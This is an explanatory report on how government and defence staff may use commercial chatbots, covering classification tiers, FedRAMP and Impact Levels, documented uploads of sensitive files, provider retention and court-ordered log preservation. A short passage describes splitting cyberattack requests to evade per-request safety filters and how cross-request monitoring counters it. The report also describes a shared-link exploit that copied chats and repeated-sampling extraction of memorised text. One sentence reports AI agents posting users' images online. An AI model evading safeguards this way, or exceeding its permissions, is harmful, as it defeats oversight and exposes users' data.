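# Rules for government and defence staff who use commercial language models

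## Commercial models, information markings and who sets the rules

A commercial language model is a text-generating AI model that a company builds and sells. ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek run on such models. Civil servants and soldiers use them much as other people do, to draft, summarise, translate and write code. But the text they paste in may contain a citizen's tax record, a negotiating position or a ship's sailing date, and most of these products process that text on a company's computers. The rules that governments have made since 2023 therefore depend on how sensitive the text is and whose computers process it.

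Many of the published rules are American, and a good part of those come from the US Defense Department (the Pentagon), which now also calls itself the Department of War. An executive order of 5 September 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring the United States Department of War* (2025), introduced the new name as a "secondary title" for letters, speeches and other non-statutory papers, but did not change the legal name. On 22 July 2026 the House of Representatives voted 216 to 212 for a defence bill that would put the new name into law, as Freking reported in *House votes to adopt Department of War renaming in annual defense bill* (2026). In late October the order was still the new name's only legal basis, according to EconoTimes' *Sean Parnell Urges Congress to Put ‘Department of War’ Name Into Law*.

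### One prompt, from keyboard to stored log

Suppose a supply officer pastes a two-page memo on fuel deliveries into a chatbot and asks for a summary. The first copy is on the officer's device, in the browser or the app. If that device is a private phone on a private connection, the agency cannot see what happens next. If it is an office computer, the request then crosses the agency's network, where the agency has its best chance to stop it. The agency can block the chatbot's address or run data-loss prevention software, which scans outgoing traffic and flags or stops marked or sensitive material. Because web traffic is encrypted, the agency has to decrypt it on its own equipment or check the text on the device before the browser sends it.

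Encryption protects the memo as it crosses the open internet, but the provider's servers must decrypt it because an ordinary model cannot summarise encrypted text. The servers check the account, add the provider's standing instructions and the earlier part of the conversation, and usually run automatic filters for abuse. The model converts the combined text into tokens, which are short pieces of words, and produces its answer one token at a time. Answering does not change the model's parameters, so the model itself retains nothing of the memo afterwards.

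Providers commonly log the prompt, any uploaded file and the answer so that they can show users their chat history, investigate misuse or, under some terms, train later models. Retention is how long they keep these logs.

Some services also search the web before they answer, so anyone assessing them has to ask where both the prompts and the search queries go. For example, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced its first department-wide chatbot, Google's Gemini for Government, in *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), and described it as "web-grounded against Google Search".

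### Five ways to obtain the same kind of model

Who could read the officer's memo depends on which copy of the model receives the request. The consumer version is the public chatbot, which anyone can use through a website or app under the company's standard terms. A business account, such as ChatGPT Enterprise, may run on the same company's computers, but the employer signs the contract, which typically bars the provider from training on the customer's text. FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services, put ChatGPT Enterprise first on a list of AI services for priority assessment. One of its recorded reasons was that the product "guarantees data separation and protection".

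A government version is a separately hosted copy that runs under a government contract and a security approval. The Pentagon opened one, ChatGPT Mil, on 31 August 2026, as Oliverio reported in *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). An air-gapped copy runs on computers with no connection to the internet or to the provider, so someone has to bring in every update by hand. The last route is an open-weight model, whose parameters an agency can download and run on its own machines, with or without a network connection.

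| Way of access | Who can read the text | Who can switch the service off |
|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | The provider's authorised staff, and any court or government that can compel the provider | The provider; the agency can only block access from its own network and devices |
| Business account | The provider's staff within the limits of the contract, and the employer's administrators | The provider and the employer |
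| Government version in an approved cloud | The agency's administrators and monitors, and vetted staff of the provider or cloud host as far as the contract and technical controls let them | The agency, the cloud host and the provider |
| Air-gapped copy | The agency's administrators and monitors, and any contractor working on site | The agency; the provider cannot do so remotely, but it can withhold updates or refuse to renew a licence |
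| Self-hosted open-weight model | The agency's administrators, and the hosting company if the agency rents its machines | The agency; the publisher cannot recall a copy already downloaded |

These are the usual arrangements, but a particular contract can differ. Options lower in the table give an agency more control but also require more work. An agency that wants sole control of the system must buy the processors, install the patches and find people to run it. Staff can't tell from the maker's name alone where their text will go. DeepSeek's public chatbot sends text to the company's servers in China, while a downloaded DeepSeek model on an isolated machine sends the company nothing. A rule that only bans or permits "DeepSeek" doesn't make clear which of these it covers.

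### What the markings mean

Whether any of those readers matters depends on what the text contains, which governments record with markings. The United States has three classified levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, which officials assign by the harm that disclosure could do. Information is Secret if disclosure could cause serious damage to national security, and Top Secret if the damage could be exceptionally grave. Everything else is unclassified, but much of it may not be freely released, although outsiders tend to take the word to mean "public". The restricted part is labelled controlled unclassified information (CUI) and includes personal records, some contract papers and many technical drawings. CUI replaces various older marks such as "for official use only", which the slides for the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* still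 give as an example of CUI.

Britain has no unclassified tier. HM Government's *Government Security Classifications Policy* (2024) has three tiers, OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET, and bases the choice on both the likely impact of a compromise and the likely level of interest from hostile actors. Under the Ministry of Justice's *Government Classification Scheme*, the vast majority of government information is OFFICIAL, including criminal justice and law enforcement information, although some of it could do damage if it were lost or appeared in the press. SECRET is for very sensitive material that needs defending against what Forces News, a British military news service, calls "determined and highly capable threat actors". Forces News also lists the six tiers Britain used until 2014, from UNCLASSIFIED through RESTRICTED to TOP SECRET, and some of those markings remain on old files.

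OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE is a warning marking within OFFICIAL, the first of the three tiers, and not a separate tier. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) explains that a compromise of OFFICIAL information usually has few or no bad consequences, but a compromise of sensitive nuclear information in the same tier could have significant ones, so that information carries the extra marking. HM Government's *Government Security Classifications Policy Quick Read* mentions further labels that can be added, including handling instructions, descriptors, prefixes and national caveats, which restrict a document by nationality.

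Australia also uses OFFICIAL and OFFICIAL: Sensitive, but it has another level, PROTECTED, between them and SECRET. National schemes therefore match only roughly. For example, permission to use a chatbot for OFFICIAL material in the UK can cover papers that a US agency would mark as controlled unclassified information (CUI) and keep off the same service.

Markings apply to individual documents, but a collection can be sensitive even when each document in it is not. Security officials call this problem aggregation, and it matters more with chatbots than it did with filing cabinets. An outsider can learn very little from one fuel delivery to one base, but may be able to work out from a year of deliveries to every base which units are preparing to move. British policy has allowed for aggregation since the present tiers came in, when HM Government warned departments that computer systems might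 need enhanced controls to manage the risks of aggregated data. American classification rules likewise let officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals something that the separate items do not. The supply officer's memo may be harmless, and so may each of ten thousand colleagues' prompts, but no official has reviewed or marked the provider's log of them as a whole.

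### Impact Levels, FedRAMP and the authority to operate

The Pentagon uses a scale of Impact Levels (IL) to approve cloud services for different kinds of information. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the department's network, maintains the scale. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) sets out four levels. IL2 is for information that is not controlled unclassified information (CUI). IL4 covers CUI, and IL5 covers CUI that needs additional protection, as well as unclassified national security systems. IL6 covers classified information up to Secret. Work above Secret follows other policies. The numbering has gaps because DISA once had six levels and merged the first into the second and the third into the fourth without renumbering the rest, according to FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide*.

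The levels differ in their technical requirements as well as their paperwork. At IL2, users reach the service over the provider's ordinary internet connection, and the Pentagon relies on the defences that the provider maintains for all its customers. From IL4 upwards, traffic passes through a Pentagon access point, where the department's own defenders can monitor it. The data must stay under US jurisdiction, and only US citizens, nationals or other "U.S. persons", which includes permanent residents, may administer the system. For IL6, DISA accepts only clouds that serve the Pentagon or the federal government and that either stand alone or connect to Secret networks. When CDAO certified the tools on its platform for CUI and IL5, it therefore allowed staff to use them for a very large amount of daily work, but not for anything marked Secret.

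DISA also wants only the owner of each system to control the keys that encrypt its stored data. This makes it harder for the provider's employees to read the data. It also lets the owner clean up a spill, in which information reaches a system not approved for it, without the provider's help. The owner destroys the key, which makes the file unreadable. For a chatbot, this protects the log better than it protects the live conversation, because the model has to work on readable text. If a service cannot give the owner the keys, the owner must analyse the risk before moving any data, and a named official must accept that risk.

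Civilian agencies rely on FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, which dates from 2011. A cloud company has its security assessed once, and every agency can reuse the evidence. The Pentagon builds on the same assessments, and its minimum is FedRAMP Moderate for ordinary systems and FedRAMP High for national security systems and Secret information. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a FedRAMP "authorization" is now a "certification", and Low, Moderate and High have become Classes B, C and D, with a new Class A for companies working towards a higher class. The new rules have applied to new certifications on the programme's newer track since July 2026, and FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) makes them mandatory for everyone from 1 January 2027. Documents from this period use both sets of terms.

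FedRAMP had a good reason for the renaming. In its original proposal, it admitted that cloud companies often mistook its "authorization" for permission to serve the whole government, and that federal employees often believed they could use any authorised service without asking their agency. Some security officials adopted services without opening the evidence.

Permission comes from the authority to operate, an official's signed acceptance of the remaining risk of running a system on a government network. According to FedRAMP's *Initial Agency Authorization*, it should identify the approved use, the information involved, the required settings and any restrictions, and it applies to the agency's own system and the way that system uses the cloud service. One agency may therefore approve a chatbot for drafting press releases while another, with the same evidence, refuses it for benefit claims.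 The law favours reuse by requiring agencies to presume that a current FedRAMP assessment is adequate, as FedRAMP notes, but this presumption covers only the quality of the company's security evidence. That evidence doesn't show whether the agency has connected its own log-in system, set a retention period or trained anyone. The signing official is responsible for those matters.

### Who writes the rules

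The legislature and the central executive set the top-level rules. FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules* recounts how Congress put FedRAMP into law at the end of 2022 and how the Office of Management and Budget, which directs administration across the US government, replaced the programme's old guidance with a new memorandum in July 2024. US presidents set the classification levels by executive order. In Britain, central government issues the classification policy, departments such as the Ministry of Justice publish guidance for their own staff, and regulators such as ONR add requirements for their industries.

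The Pentagon's chief information officer allows the department's components, including the armed services, to buy cloud services. DISA writes the technical requirements with support from the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence service. It also recommends that the NSA evaluate any key-management service that a cloud company offers. Each component then decides which of its data and missions an outside cloud may host. An armed service can set stricter rules than the department, as the US Space Force did in 2023 when it paused its staff's use of web-based generative AI.

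The last layer is the least visible and has the most to do. The "mission owner" (DISA's term), usually a programme manager, picks the Impact Level, chooses the provider, writes procedures for handling data spills into the contract and assembles the case for an authority to operate. A separate authorising official decides whether to grant that authority. A lower layer can usually tighten a higher layer's rules but can seldom loosen them, so staff may find that their own base blocks a tool the department has announced for everyone.

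In 2023, several agencies first responded to public chatbots by banning them or pausing their use. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform opened in December 2025 and grew from 80,000 users at launch to 1.5 million by June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on the platform at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). By late September, more than 2 million people had used it in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

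## Leaks through what staff type and what the provider stores

GenAI.mil gives American military staff an approved place to paste a memo, but they can still open a public chatbot on any device that does not block it. Official text can leak first when an employee sends the chatbot something that should have stayed on the agency's own systems. It can leak again from the company that runs the chatbot, which holds a copy and may show it to reviewers, hand it to a court or leave it in a database that anyone can open.

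Journalists call all of these events leaks, but they differ in what has been proved. In most of the documented government cases, there is proof only of the upload. An agency can show fairly easily that information left it, because its own network records may include the upload. It is harder to establish whether an outsider read the information, since most of the evidence is on the provider's servers. Harm is harder still to prove, because a flood victim who gets a call from a fraudster can't tell where the fraudster found the number.

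### The acting head of CISA and the contracting files

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that defends the US government's civilian networks. Madhu Gottumukkala joined CISA in May 2025 and became its acting head. DHS was blocking ChatGPT for its other employees at the time, but he requested and received special permission to use it from CISA's Office of the Chief Information Officer, Sakellariadis (2026) reported in Politico on 27 January 2026. That summer he uploaded CISA contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT. The documents carried "for official use only", an old marking for controlled unclassified information.

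Sensors on CISA's network flagged the uploads in August, several times in the first week alone. Senior DHS officials then reviewed whether the uploads had harmed government security, and Gottumukkala went through the material with them. Neither DHS nor CISA has published the review's conclusions. Sakellariadis relied on four DHS officials, who spoke anonymously for fear of retribution, and later accounts such as TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* rely on the same four officials.

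CISA spokeswoman Marci McCarthy told Politico that Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place" and that the use was "short-term and limited". She said he last used it in mid-July 2025, under a temporary exception that some other employees also had, and that CISA still blocked ChatGPT by default. A last use in mid-July does not fit with alerts in August. The sensors may have reported late, or one side may have the dates wrong, and someone would have to check the logs to find out.

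In a letter dated 5 February 2026, Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked Gottumukkala eight questions and gave him two weeks to answer (Grassley, 2026). He asked whether Politico's allegations were accurate, why Gottumukkala had sought the public version, and how his use compared with what CISA had allowed. He also requested every uploaded document and an unredacted copy of the review, and asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the files. Grassley took the facts of the case from Politico, so his letter does not independently confirm them, but his questions usefully list what the report left open.

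CISA's default block kept ChatGPT away from employees who had no exception, and its sensors detected the files Gottumukkala uploaded, but the controls did not stop the uploads. The officials' account suggests that CISA had set its data-loss prevention software to report uploads rather than block them, at least for a user with an exception. The files were also easy to detect because "for official use only" is a fixed phrase that software can search for. If Gottumukkala had retyped the substance of a contract in his own words, there would have been no such phrase to find. A narrower exception that gave him access to ChatGPT but still blocked marked files would probably have kept the documents in with little inconvenience to him. DHS also has its own chatbot, DHSChat, which it configured to keep prompts and documents on federal networks.

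If the four officials are right, contracting material left federal systems and reached OpenAI's servers. Nobody has produced evidence that an outsider read it or that anyone used it in a way that harmed the government.

### A spreadsheet of flood victims

The figures for an Australian case are firmer because the agency involved published them. The New South Wales (NSW) Reconstruction Authority runs a programme that offers to buy, raise or help rebuild houses in the north of the state, which flooded badly in 2022. Its *Resilient Homes Program data breach* says that between 12 and 15 March 2025 a temporary employee uploaded an Excel file about applicants to ChatGPT, which the authority had not authorised. The file had 10 columns and more than 12,000 rows.

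The public learned of the breach on a public holiday in October. iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT* gave the first estimate, "up to 3000" people. Forensic analysts later reduced this to 2,031, so counting each row as a person would have overstated the breach almost sixfold. The file contained names, addresses, dates of birth, contact details, some health information and a few remarks on people's finances. It did not contain bank details or passport, driving licence, tax file or health insurance card numbers, the items most useful for identity theft.

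The NSW Reconstruction Authority says it has no evidence that the data is public or that a third party has obtained it, and believes the risk of misuse is low. It relies largely on monitoring the internet and the dark web for copies. That is a sensible check for stolen data on sale, but it can't detect someone reading the file inside the company that received it. On 26 March 2026, a year after the upload, an entry in the authority's statutory register of breaches still listed the period for which the information was available as "Ongoing", which suggests that the authority could not confirm that the exposure had ended.

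The case was expensive for the authority even though there was no proof that anyone had read the data. It had to hire forensic analysts, notify the privacy commissioner, write to everyone in the programme and offer identity protection and counselling. An independent review then found weaknesses in its governance, training and data security. The authority has since blocked uploads of personal information to AI tools and limited manual downloads from its main systems, including the one that handles grant applications. The download limit may be the more useful measure, because an employee who cannot export 12,000 rows cannot copy them to a chatbot, a private email or a memory stick.

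Companies had the same problem earlier. In spring 2023, Samsung engineers pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT, and Samsung then restricted the use of such tools.

### How many officials use unapproved tools

The two known cases do not show how many others went undetected. The closest thing to a measure is a survey by the information company Thomson Reuters for its *2026 Future of Professionals Report*. About 27% of government professionals admitted to using AI tools that their organisation had not approved, compared with 34% of professionals in general. People tend to under-report their own rule-breaking, so the true figures are probably higher.

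In Canada, KPMG (2025) found that half of the public servants who used AI at work were using publicly available tools, while only 22% of public sector organisations had adopted AI. Some of this use may have been allowed, since some employers permit publicly available tools for harmless text. KPMG also sells advice on AI policy. Still, the gap between the two figures suggests that one cause of the problem is that many staff started using AI before their employers offered them any.

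The largest of these surveys covers 3,335 public servants in ten countries. The polling company Public First conducted it for the Center for Data Innovation, with Google's sponsorship. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that more than 70% of respondents use AI, but only 18% think their governments use it effectively. The 70% includes people who use approved tools, so it shows how many officials could make a mistake like the one in New South Wales, not how many have.

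These headline figures don't show what the officials pasted. They count an economist who asks a chatbot to repair a spreadsheet formula the same as a caseworker who uploads a benefit claim. The surveys support the claim that unapproved use is common in government, but they provide little evidence of how much sensitive text has leaked.

### How long the companies keep a chat, and who reads it

What a provider does with the text it receives depends heavily on the type of account. OpenAI saves an ordinary ChatGPT conversation until the user deletes it. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from the account at once, and the company schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. The exceptions are chats it has already de-identified and separated from the account, and anything it must keep for security or legal reasons. A "temporary chat" stays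 out of the user's history, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days.

ChatGPT can save an uploaded file separately from the conversation, and in that case deleting the conversation does not delete the file. An official who uploads a contract by mistake has to delete the conversation and also check for a saved copy of the file.

People as well as machines routinely read some of this text. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked internal documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts. The contractors rate and criticise the chatbot's replies, and they sometimes see whole conversations. They do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, though it acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review. Removing personal information protects private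 citizens better than it protects governments, because the fuel memo still shows which base receives how much fuel even without the supply officer's name. Cox's report does not show that any reviewer has read a government document.

Consumer chats may also be used for training, and a model could then reproduce a passage for a stranger. ChatGPT users can switch this off in their settings, and OpenAI leaves temporary chats out of training. The other large companies had broadly similar consumer terms in 2025 but kept chats for different periods. Google kept chats in its Gemini app for 18 months by default. If human reviewers had examined a chat, Google kept it for up to three years, even if the user deleted the original. Microsoft kept consumer Copilot conversations for 18 months by default. In autumn 2025, Anthropic began asking Claude's consumer users whether it could train on their chats.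 If they agree, it may keep those chats for up to five years.

A business account affects whether the provider trains on customers' data more than it affects what the provider stores. OpenAI does not train on its business customers' data by default, and Google and Microsoft make similar promises for their workplace products. But ChatGPT Enterprise saves chats indefinitely by default. According to OpenAI's guidance for administrators, they can set a time limit, but not one shorter than 90 days. An agency that kept the default settings would slowly build up the large, unreviewed log that makes aggregation a problem.

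Retention is shorter for software that sends prompts directly to the model through a programming interface (API). OpenAI removes API prompts and answers from its logs after 30 days (Lightcap, 2025, *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*). Approved customers can get "zero data retention", under which OpenAI stores neither prompts nor answers.

| Product | How long the provider keeps chats | Does the provider train on them? |
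|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Yes, unless the user switches it off |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Until the user deletes them, or for a period of at least 90 days that the employer chooses | Not by default |
| OpenAI's API | 30 days, or not at all with zero data retention | Not by default |
| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for businesses | At least 30 days, unless Anthropic authorises an exception | Not by default |
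| Gemini app (2025 terms) | 18 months by default; up to three years after human review | Yes, unless the user switches it off |
| Copilot consumer app (2025 terms) | 18 months by default | In many countries, unless the user switches it off |
| Claude consumer app (2025 terms) | Up to five years if the user allows training; otherwise until deletion, then up to 30 days | The user chooses |

For a government version, the contract and the security approval set the retention periods, so the maker's public terms are a poor guide. An agency that wants the provider to retain nothing may still want to keep its own log, because records laws can require it to keep what officials wrote and received. The usual solution is for the agency to store the log and the provider to store nothing.

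### The 2026 dispute over zero retention

That arrangement became harder to get in the summer of 2026, at least for one company's strongest models. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, it required businesses to let it keep prompts and answers for at least 30 days. Anthropic said zero data retention was not available for these models on any platform, including other companies' clouds. Customers who needed it could keep using older models.

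The reason for storing text for a month was safety monitoring. Someone who wants a model's help with a cyberattack can split the work into requests that each look innocent, or repeatedly test the safeguards from several accounts. A filter that checks each request separately and keeps no record will miss the pattern. But a hospital, bank or ministry may have promised, or be legally required, not to leave its text with a supplier for that long.

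On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a way round this, a system called Private Safety Processing. According to Willing's *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* (2026), the customer keeps the record of past interactions on infrastructure it controls, and automated monitors look for patterns across that record. If they find one, OpenAI receives a signal with the type of activity but not the text. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores the record itself, encrypted with keys that the customer controls.

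A defence agency's ordinary work may resemble misuse. For example, a military team that tests its own networks for weaknesses could set off the monitors. Willing notes that a customer who wants to appeal or explain has to share relevant information with OpenAI, so the team would have to disclose some of its work or accept the restriction.

Anthropic softened its rule soon afterwards, though by less than the headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* suggests. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* still requires 30 days' retention for these models unless Anthropic has expressly exempted the organisation. One route to an exemption is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a programme that lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026, and meanwhile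 offered Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 to all commercial customers under the standard policy.

So an agency that checked a provider's terms in the spring could find different terms attached to a model released that summer. OpenAI also reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero data retention. Buying a model through a cloud host doesn't always keep the text from the model's maker. AWS offers certain models only to customers who choose a setting under which Amazon keeps data and shares it with the model's provider. A single administrator could change that setting and let text reach a company the agency had meant to keep out. "Zero retention" may cover only prompts and answers, so CX Today advises buyers to ask also about metadata, safety signals and who holds the encryption keys.

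### A court order against deletion

All of these terms include an exception for legal duties, which a court order triggered on a very large scale in 2025. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of what the chatbot had produced. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and set apart all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted and data that privacy law entitled them to have erased. Within days OpenAI asked her to reconsider, and she refused (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*). She thought it too early to weigh the burden on OpenAI against the value of the evidence.

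The effect depended on the account. Lightcap listed ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team as covered, along with API customers who had no zero-retention agreement. ChatGPT Enterprise, the education version and zero-retention customers were exempt. For four months, OpenAI therefore kept chats that civil servants deleted from personal accounts, while colleagues with Enterprise accounts could still delete theirs.

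The CISA uploads happened during this period. Gottumukkala used the public version of ChatGPT, so if anyone deleted those conversations in August 2025, OpenAI had to move the logs into its preserved store instead of erasing them. The order covered output logs, which would include any summary ChatGPT wrote of a contract. It is less clear whether the order also covered the uploaded files. Either way, a request to OpenAI of the kind Grassley asked about might not have removed everything.

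The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which the parties negotiated, ended the general duty to preserve new logs on 26 September 2025. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set apart, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to a list of web domains, mostly news sites. The preserved store therefore still included American officials' deleted chats but no longer included those of British officials. In an update on 22 October, Lightcap said that the remaining data dated from April to September 2025 and that only a small, audited legal and security team could access it.

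The court ordered OpenAI to disclose chat logs as well as keep them. In early January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Judge Wang's order that OpenAI give the plaintiffs 20 million logs. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026), she had relied on three safeguards: a sample far smaller than the tens of billions of logs in existence, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order limiting how the recipients may use the logs. In March she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected books and articles, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported.

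These rulings give opposing lawyers and experts access to users' conversations. Some of those users may have been officials, and none of the reported safeguards filters out government text. Removing names does little to protect a document whose subject is sensitive. There is no public evidence that anyone has found such a document in the logs or misused one.

In July 2026 the news organisations asked for sanctions against OpenAI, accusing it of deleting chat logs and hiding its ability to search them (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). In early November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the court could decide the case without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The practical lesson for an agency has been the same since May 2025. A court with authority over a provider can,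 without asking the agency, suspend the provider's promise to delete text.

### Shared links, open databases and the apps in between

In the summer of 2025, private ChatGPT conversations appeared in ordinary Google searches, without the conditions that courts impose on who may look. The chatbot's sharing feature had a tick-box that let search engines find the shared page, and many users seem not to have understood what it did. OpenAI withdrew the option once the press noticed. Strangers certainly read some of those conversations, whereas no one has established that strangers read the CISA files or the flood victims' spreadsheet.

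Researchers at Parameter Labs later found a fault in shared links that did not depend on the user ticking the wrong box. An attacker could build a shared chat that ran hostile code in the browser of anyone who opened it while logged in, and the code could copy all of that person's private conversations to another server. According to InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, the researchers told OpenAI on 18 October 2026 and the company finished the repair on 26 October. They had tried the attack only on their own test accounts, which proved the weakness but not that anyone's chats had been stolen. Retention matters to the user as well as the provider, because an attacker who gets into an account can take every chat saved in it.

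In September 2026 OpenAI also disclosed that its AI agents had posted ChatGPT users' images on the internet in 53 cases (*OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online*, The Brussels Times, 2026). The users had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data, and the images had passed through a filter meant to disconnect them from their owners. OpenAI said that the links were not publicly accessible and that most of the images had since come down, but it did not say what the images showed. The incident gives agencies a reason to care about the training setting even if they do not expect a model to memorise anything, because material collected for training can leak in other ways.

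Other companies have left stored data unprotected. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database on the internet with no password. It contained more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. DeepSeek closed off access after Wiz contacted it. Wiz's researchers had seen some of the contents, and it is not known whether anyone else had accessed the database before them.

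Much larger exposures followed in 2026 at companies that do not build the leading models. Chat & Ask AI is a wrapper, an app that passes its users' questions to other companies' models and keeps its own record of the exchange. A mistake in the settings of its database let an independent researcher access 300 million messages from more than 25 million people, 404 Media reported. He extracted a sample of a million messages to analyse, so in this case an outsider did read users' chats, though apparently with good intentions. He told the app's maker, Codeway, on 20 January, and it fixed the fault within hours. Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users* points out that the database may have been open long before that, and that nobody can easily tell who else copied it.

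In October the news site Cybernews found an open storage area belonging to the AI platform 302.ai. It held 17.6 million files, including private chats and business documents, according to Abdullahi's *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (2026). More than 144,000 of the files were chat logs containing personal information, though Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) reports that nobody had confirmed any malicious access.

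Neither report identifies a government document in the exposed material, but an official who uses such an app puts text in one more place where it could be exposed. Both the app's maker and the company whose model answers the question may store the text, and even a careful contract between the agency and OpenAI or Google does not bind the app's maker. The researcher who discovered the error in Chat & Ask AI scanned 200 iPhone apps for it and found it in 103. Staff can still use such apps if their agency blocks only the web addresses of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek.

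## Leaks through training data and connected documents

Court orders, shared links and open databases expose text from a provider's logs. If the provider trained the model on a prompt, the model could also reveal that prompt to a stranger. When an agency connects a model to its own files, the model may show a document to an employee who has no right to see it, or send it to an outsider.

### Four steps from a prompt to a stranger's answer

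A passage from the supply officer's fuel memo can reach another user's answer through training only if the provider keeps the memo and selects it for training, the model memorises the passage, and the other user enters a prompt that elicits it. The chance of such a leak is the product of the probabilities of these four steps, each calculated assuming the earlier steps have happened, so it is zero if any step is impossible.

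Zero retention removes the first step, and a contract that bars training removes the second, if the company keeps to it. Outsiders cannot observe either step, but they can test the other two by prompting a model and comparing its output with text they already have.

### How researchers measure memorisation

The usual test gives a model the opening of a passage from its training data and checks whether it continues with the exact words. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) calls a string extractable with k tokens of context if the model produces it exactly when given the k tokens that precede it in the training data. Suppose the training data includes the sentence "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model completes the first four words with that number, the number is extractable with four words of context. Many experiments give the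 model 50 tokens (about 38 words) and check whether it produces the next 50.

This test makes one attempt and gives a yes or a no. Chatbots usually pick each word partly at random, however, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore asked how often a passage appears over many attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, it fails with probability 1 − q, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. At least one succeeds with probability

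1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each attempt to extract a passage independently has a 0.1% chance of success, 1,000 attempts have about a 63% chance of extracting it at least once. Roughly 3,000 attempts raise that chance to 95%, and a program can easily send that many requests automatically. An attacker who keeps trying may therefore extract a passage that looks safe in a single test. A provider reduces this risk by limiting each user's requests.

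A one-in-a-thousand chance of producing an exact passage is very high. The probability of a 50-token passage is the product of 50 probabilities, so a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would produce the passage only about 0.5% of the time. To reach 0.1%, it has to average about 87% per token, which models seldom do with distinctive text they have not memorised.

The formula also assumes that the attacker already has the words before the passage. Anyone can look these up for a published novel. An outsider might guess the standard heading of a fuel memo, but thousands of memos share that heading, so the most likely continuation would probably be generic.

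### Why a sentence typed once is a weak candidate

Each time a model sees a passage in training, its parameters shift slightly towards predicting that passage. Repeated copies push the parameters in the same direction, while later training on other text can erase the effect of a single copy. Larger models have more parameters to store such detail. Carlini and colleagues tested four models of one family on a sample weighted towards repeated text, and the share of the sample they could extract rose by 19 percentage points with each tenfold increase in model size. The models rarely reproduced strings that were repeated only a few times in the training data.

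The effect of model size also appears in newer measurements. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) compared three sizes of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. Word-for-word extraction of *The Great Gatsby* rose from 1.21% with 7 billion parameters to 20.91% with 70 billion.

Studies of finished models can't easily separate the effect of repetition from that of predictable wording. To separate them, *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted book passages, biographies, chats and other material into training data between 0 and 256 times. The models had 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The same number of copies generally had less effect in the larger collection. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller collection, four copies of a Wikipedia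 passage left a statistical trace, but the model began to reproduce text exactly only at 16 copies. When the researchers inserted text only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised it. Text inserted only in the last quarter was easier to extract than text spread throughout training.

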